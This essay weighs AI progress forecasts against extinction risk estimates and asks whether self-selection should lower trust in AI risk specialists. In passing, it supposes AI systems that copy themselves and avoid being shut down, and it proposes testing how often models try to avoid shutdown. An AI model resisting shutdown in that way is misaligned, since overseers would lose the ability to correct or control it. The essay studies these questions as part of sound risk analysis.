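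AI progress has already outpaced many of the panel's forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared predictions from the previous 18 months with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, while experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

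Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast faster progress than most. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of the experts, superforecasters and public. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

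Machine-learning researchers were as wrong as other forecasters about how soon AI would solve major mathematical problems. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

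Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has a stake in the finding that most people were too slow. But he lists his own misses, and the scores and revenues are easy to check. He also notes that most forecasters, including the slower ones, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had assumed that the world changes slowly even when technology changes quickly, and so far the economy fits that assumption better than the benchmarks do.

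### From capabilities to catastrophe

An outsider might conclude that AI experts have earned more trust about extinction, since they were more accurate about AI. The conclusion depends on how much of the disagreement about extinction was a disagreement about capabilities. Take powerful AI to be necessary for a catastrophe. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe, if there is powerful AI)

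The two sides of the adversarial collaboration already agreed on the probability that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. Dividing their final median risk estimates by that probability gives a rough value for the risk if powerful AI does arrive, about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. If fast progress made the sceptics certain that it would arrive by 2100, their overall risk estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

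Some of the sceptics, however, thought that 2100 was too soon for dangerous AI, and if AI improves faster than they expected, there will be less time to make it safe. Todd's evidence weakens that reason for calm. It has little bearing on their other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone or the lack of evidence that AI systems would want to.

The participants saw little connection between capabilities and risk. One of the candidate cruxes was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics thought this more likely than the worried group did (20% against 10%). If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant would lower theirs from 24% to 20%. If the problems that AI solved in 2026 meet the question's terms, a development that both groups thought unlikely should barely change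 their estimates. Neither group's median estimate would change if American economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is no better as a test. If the risk were the same every year and added up to 20% between 2023 and 2100, the probability of three years without a catastrophe would be about 99.1%. On the sceptics' view it is almost exactly 100%, so three such years would favour the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of about 1.01.

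More tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answer will again be mainly evidence about capabilities. The METR question is more closely related to the danger, since an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down would be harder to control. But even if METR found all those abilities, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1%, and the median worried participant would still put it at 25%.

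## Whether self-selection should lower trust in AI risk specialists

Neither the forecasting record nor a few more years without a catastrophe will settle who is right about extinction, so outsiders still have to decide how much the specialists' worry should count. A sceptic can argue that it should count for little:

1. Most AI risk specialists joined the field because they already thought the risk was high.
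2. A field that recruits this way will agree that the risk is high even if it is low, so its agreement carries little information.
3. Outsiders should heavily discount estimates that carry little information.
4. So outsiders should heavily discount the specialists' estimates.

Some people close to the field accept the first premise. A commenter on *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that people who regard AI risk as bad science fiction may never join the effective altruism movement. Another commenter on the post thinks effective altruists are the leading experts on the subject only "by default", because everyone else has thought about it so much less.

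This can happen even if the specialists are rational. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a post on LessWrong, describes perfectly rational researchers who start from the same assumptions and want the same things, but come across different evidence. Those who have seen the most alarming evidence about AI have the most reason to study it further, so they enter the field and the others don't. A commenter objected that rational people who trust each other's rationality can't go on disagreeing, citing a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. The author replied that agreement would require researchers to share all their beliefs faster than they could form new ones.

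### Why critics distrust the estimates

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, thinks selection affects arguments as well as people. A small and intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community has put the same effort into arguments that it isn't. Someone who thinks the case is nonsense won't usually spend a career refuting it. One of Sempere's colleagues compares this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders outnumber full-time critics and sincerely feel that they win the debates. Specialists could probably answer the neuroscientists and engineers who were unconvinced and left if those skeptics had to defend their doubts on the spot, but the debate might be much closer if the skeptics had spent years on their objections. The colleague adds that this doesn't show the specialists are wrong, since defenders of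 evolution had equally thorough answers to creationists.

A model by the economist Philip Trammell, discussed in *But have they engaged with the arguments*, shows how believers can feel secure even if most people who hear their case reject it. Suppose 1,000 people consider a five-step case for AI risk, and at each step a fifth of those remaining disagree and leave. About 200 leave at the first step, then 160, 128, 102 and 82, and 328 people accept the whole case. Two-thirds have rejected it, but no single objection has convinced more than a fifth of the original group, so believers can treat each kind of critic as a small minority. Sempere has heard worried people say that every newcomer has a private reason for disagreeing, as the model predicts. The 328 could still be right, because people would leave in the same pattern if all their objections were mistaken.

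In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are guesses. An insurer can justify a probability by counting accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate how often large asteroids hit by combining physics with records of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a comparable set of past cases or a reliable theory for extinction by AI.

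A good forecasting record is also weak evidence that someone's estimates of small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to show reliably that the first is better.

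They also think selection pushes the guesses upward. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it easy to imagine AI changing it for the worse. They say a high p(doom) has become a way for safety researchers to show commitment, and they suspect that worry about extinction also draws people into forecasting.

These criticisms are reasons to distrust low estimates as well as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they leave those aside, arguing that the burden of proof is on people who use high estimates to support restricting AI development. That may be a fair rule for governments, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to know how large the risk is.

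In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, defends putting probabilities on such events, partly because people can then track how accurate the forecasts are. But the precise numbers deserve little weight, at least when they come from the public. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* describes a 2023 survey that asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they gave a percentage, and one in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as being struck by lightning. Specialists have thought about the question more, so the format may affect them less.

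In the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, Pierson and Gibert interview David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written several critiques of arguments about existential risk. Thorstad treats a forecast as a mixture of truth, random noise and the shared bias of the forecaster's community. When the truth is hard to find, noise and bias make up most of the forecast. He worries less about who joins the community than about what happens to them after they join. He has seen effective altruists change their views about the worst threat together, by orders of magnitude, and thinks they are talking each other into positions.

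Thorstad also thinks the community has a poor record. He says Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI to build a superintelligent AI, because he thought nothing else could save humanity from self-replicating nanotechnology. Yudkowsky now thinks such an AI would kill everyone. This is a failure, but it is stronger evidence about Yudkowsky and his early circle than about specialists who joined decades later. The nanotechnology never arrived, whereas AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected.

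People who want to prevent the worst catastrophe also have to choose among threats, and the one that looks most dangerous will often be one whose danger they have overestimated. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high* (titotal, 2026) simulates a researcher who assesses 100 threats, most of them tiny, and comes within a factor of 100 of the truth about two-thirds of the time. The researcher typically gives the top-ranked threat about a 1% chance of ending humanity when the true chance is nearer one in a million. The median overestimate is a factor of 60,000.

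As titotal acknowledges, the inputs are very uncertain, and the result depends heavily on them. If two-thirds of the researcher's estimates were within a factor of three of the true value, the same distribution of threats would imply dividing the top estimate by only about three. So someone who thinks specialists know a good deal about AI will make a much smaller correction than someone who thinks they are guessing.

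### Replies to each premise

Few people grow up fearing AI, and some specialists, such as Hinton, changed their minds after years of building it. So the first premise is too simple. The sceptic can reply that the people persuaded by the evidence are still a selected group, because those it didn't persuade went into other work. People can also change their minds for reasons other than evidence. Sempere notices that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many specialists live, tend to become more worried. He thinks taking people out of their normal lives makes them more receptive to new ideas, true or false.

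He quotes a former co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, who said the organisers had often hoped to frighten participants about AI and recruit some of them. A commenter who had attended two of the workshops found neither dishonest. The commenter also said that the idea of AI overthrowing humanity sounds so strange that it was hard to weigh the arguments properly without friends who took it seriously. Both accounts could be true, and in both, the people someone spends time with affect what they believe.

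The second premise is correct in that recruitment could produce much of the gap between specialists and other researchers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 47% of machine-learning researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or disempowerment. If safety organisations hired at random from that 47%, the median estimate in the field would be at least 10% even if nobody learned anything from working in it. Surveys of safety specialists have found medians between 10% and 30%.

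But self-selection may also affect sceptical forecasters. A commenter on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a discussion of the persuasion tournament, pointed out that forecasters who came to think the existential risk from AI was above 1% might already have left to become safety researchers.

This effect is probably too small to explain the superforecasters' low estimates. A quarter of those in the tournament gave AI extinction a chance of 1% or more. Departures could have lowered the group's median from 1% to the tournament's 0.38% only if one worried forecaster had left for every two forecasters who stayed. Nobody has counted the departures, but that rate seems far too high. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that worried people are drawn to forecasting, the bias would raise the estimates instead.

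Self-selection into safety work may not explain the AI experts' side of the tournament's gap either. Another commenter thought many of these experts had given extinction only a little more thought than an ordinary AI researcher had, but later became less sure.

Even if outsiders accept the first two premises, the third implies only that they should discount the specialists' testimony. They should then return to their earlier estimate of the risk, which may not be low. Discounting the testimony also doesn't weaken the specialists' arguments. An outsider can check whether a system with almost any goal would do better by avoiding shutdown, without knowing how anyone came to work on the question.

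Sempere's point about missing objections is the obvious reply, since an outsider who reads everything written on the subject will mostly read people who were worried enough to write about it. One commenter answered that the field is now old enough for this to matter less. If worried people have put in ten times as much effort as sceptics, that affects who finds the tenth argument much more than who finds the thousandth. But the commenter conceded that the sceptics' efforts had been shallower, more like trying to win an argument in the office than working on the subject full time.

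Some people in or near the field look for objections. When critics linked AI Impacts' survey to effective altruism, Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI driving humanity extinct. A funder that supports existential-risk research gave Thorstad money for one of his critical papers.

Professional philosophy hasn't supplied many more critics. Two journals rejected Thorstad's critique of the claim that AI systems will tend to seek power, and one editor worried that even a critical paper would lend the claim legitimacy. Thorstad himself refuses to write academic responses to forum posts, where much of the debate takes place. Outsiders who wait for philosophy journals to find the flaws in the case for AI risk may be waiting for people who think the case is not worth answering. Both the lack of published refutations and the lack of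 interest from journals are therefore only weak evidence about whether the case is sound.

Outsiders should also check whether specialists have already corrected their estimates. An 80,000 Hours employee, commenting on Sempere's essay, described reaching a figure near 5% by taking the estimates of well-informed, very worried people and reducing them for the reasons Sempere gives. Discounting that figure again would correct for the same bias twice. The employee was also concerned that worried people might state more extreme numbers if they expected everyone else to discount them, though another commenter hadn't seen this happen.

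Sempere gives less weight to the specialists' views but is still worried. He thinks risk estimates of 70% or 80% are probably wrong and puts the risk at around 10%.

### AI risk compared with the philosophy of religion

The sceptical argument relies heavily on the example of philosophers of religion, most of whom are theists in large part because of who enters the field. The table compares them with AI risk specialists.

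| | Philosophers of religion | AI risk specialists | Trust AI specialists more or less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they formed the belief | Mostly before studying the arguments | Mostly as students or adults | More |
| Tie to identity | Often family, church and upbringing | Often friends and a social movement | Somewhat more |
| Pay and status | Some jobs at religious institutions | Jobs that depend on the risk seeming serious, but better pay elsewhere | Unclear |
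| Leaving | Can cost a job or a marriage | Usually easier | Unclear |
| Checkable predictions | Almost none | Some about AI's abilities and behaviour, none about extinction | More |
| Scrutiny by outsiders | Centuries of criticism | Little sustained criticism | Less |

The difference in age is large but easy to overrate. A belief someone formed at 25 after reading an argument is more likely to depend on evidence than one absorbed from their parents. But some people encounter the case for AI risk at summer camps and university groups, where they also make their friends. Sempere worked with a rationality camp for young people and was alarmed by how easily isolation changed participants' views. Changing their minds about AI may mean disappointing their closest friends. Specialists who came from ordinary machine-learning jobs face less of this pressure, so their testimony deserves more weight.

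The influence of money is harder to judge. One commenter on the tournament said that anyone seeking wealth or fame could find many better careers than safety research. Another replied that safety researchers' jobs and standing depend entirely on the risk being high. Replies to this argument often compare the money in safety work with the money in building AI. Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast Into AI Safety, estimated that AI safety received about $180 million in 2024, while private investment in AI was about $150 billion. Companies have also offered leading AI researchers signing bonuses of tens of millions of dollars.

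A programmer who turns down such an offer to work on safety probably believes the danger is real. The comparison doesn't help with philosophers and policy researchers, who have no such offers and whose best available job may be at a well-funded institute. A sacrifice also shows only that a belief is sincere, which few people doubted in either field.

When specialists can easily leave a field, their individual views are more believable but their consensus is less informative. A safety researcher who stops worrying can often move to another technical job, so fewer people will have to defend a view they no longer hold. But the doubters who leave also disappear from surveys. In a field that was hard to leave, they would have stayed and, if honest about their doubts, been counted.

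The best reason to trust AI specialists more than philosophers of religion is that some of their claims can be checked, such as predictions of what next year's systems will be able to do. So far, their predictions have been less wrong than those of superforecasters. This is modest support, because success at predicting abilities doesn't carry over easily to predicting extinction.

The best reason to trust AI risk specialists less is that their arguments lack scrutiny. Generations of philosophers have attacked arguments for God, and a believer who studies the subject has to deal with Hume's objections. A newcomer to AI safety can read for months without coming across a critic who has spent as long on the question. *Epistemics*, a series on Thorstad's blog, adds that many of the effective altruism movement's influential texts come from young authors without advanced degrees or many scholarly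 publications. Fewer qualified people have therefore checked these texts, though that doesn't make them wrong.

Philosophers of religion have their own version of this problem, since many atheist philosophers have never studied the arguments for God closely. But there the difficulty is that too few philosophers read the literature, which already includes objections to those arguments.

### Adjustments an outsider can make

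Asking specialists what they believed before they joined would address the first premise. A training fellowship could ask all its applicants, including those it rejects, to estimate the risk when they apply and again two years later. If the fellows' median estimate is 25% both times, their agreement mostly reflects who applied. If it rises from 5% to 25% while the rejected applicants stay near 5%, something about the fellowship changed their minds. Comparing fellows who moved to the Bay Area with fellows who studied the same material at home would help to show whether the arguments or the people around them caused the change.

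Outsiders also need to count the people who considered the arguments and left the field. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* attributes its author's former belief partly to how people write probabilities. Percentages make extremely small figures look absurd, the essay argues, so people settle on larger ones. The author thinks there is a good argument that safety work has less than a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of being effective, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that. One person's change of mind, in either direction, shows little about how common such changes are. A fellowship could trace all its past participants and report how many left the field because they stopped finding the case convincing, and how many left for money or family.

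Another adjustment is to account for what each person believed at the start. In *Ingroup deference*, Trammell (2023) suggests that someone who learns that effective altruists held unusual beliefs on a question from the outset should move back toward what people outside the movement believe.

Suppose a safety researcher has lowered her estimate of AI risk from 60% to 30%, and an engineer with no ties to the movement has gone from 1% to 10%. Her estimate is still higher, but her change of mind is a reason to worry less, and the engineer's is a reason to worry more. Judging by changes of mind rather than current estimates would be unfair to a community that held unusual views early because it had noticed something important. But outsiders who later studied the evidence should then have moved toward the community's view, and those changes would count.

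Pairing opposed groups can correct for missing objections, but only if the sceptics have time to develop theirs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, eight weeks of debate changed hardly anyone's views. Thorstad had much longer to develop his objections. In 2020 he took a research post at an Oxford institute with ties to effective altruism, and his contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a top moral priority. He says he started working on it mostly because it was his job, and he became one of its best-known critics.

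One philosopher is too few to show much, especially since he already had doubts about the movement's turn toward the far future. But a funder could offer the same kind of post for three years to ten philosophers with no settled view on AI, pair each with a specialist, and publish what all ten thought at the beginning and the end.

Outsiders can also look for questions that will be answered soon. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can forecast AI milestones and that success at this is evidence of skill. They warn against choosing milestones that are easy to define but mean little. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but weren't alarmed, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate-level exams.

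A better question would be about behaviour that worried specialists expect and sceptics doubt. Before a company releases a new model, both sides could publish forecasts of how often the model will try to avoid being shut down in a particular test. The results would be available within months and would be more direct evidence about the danger than an exam score, although a system might behave differently outside the test.
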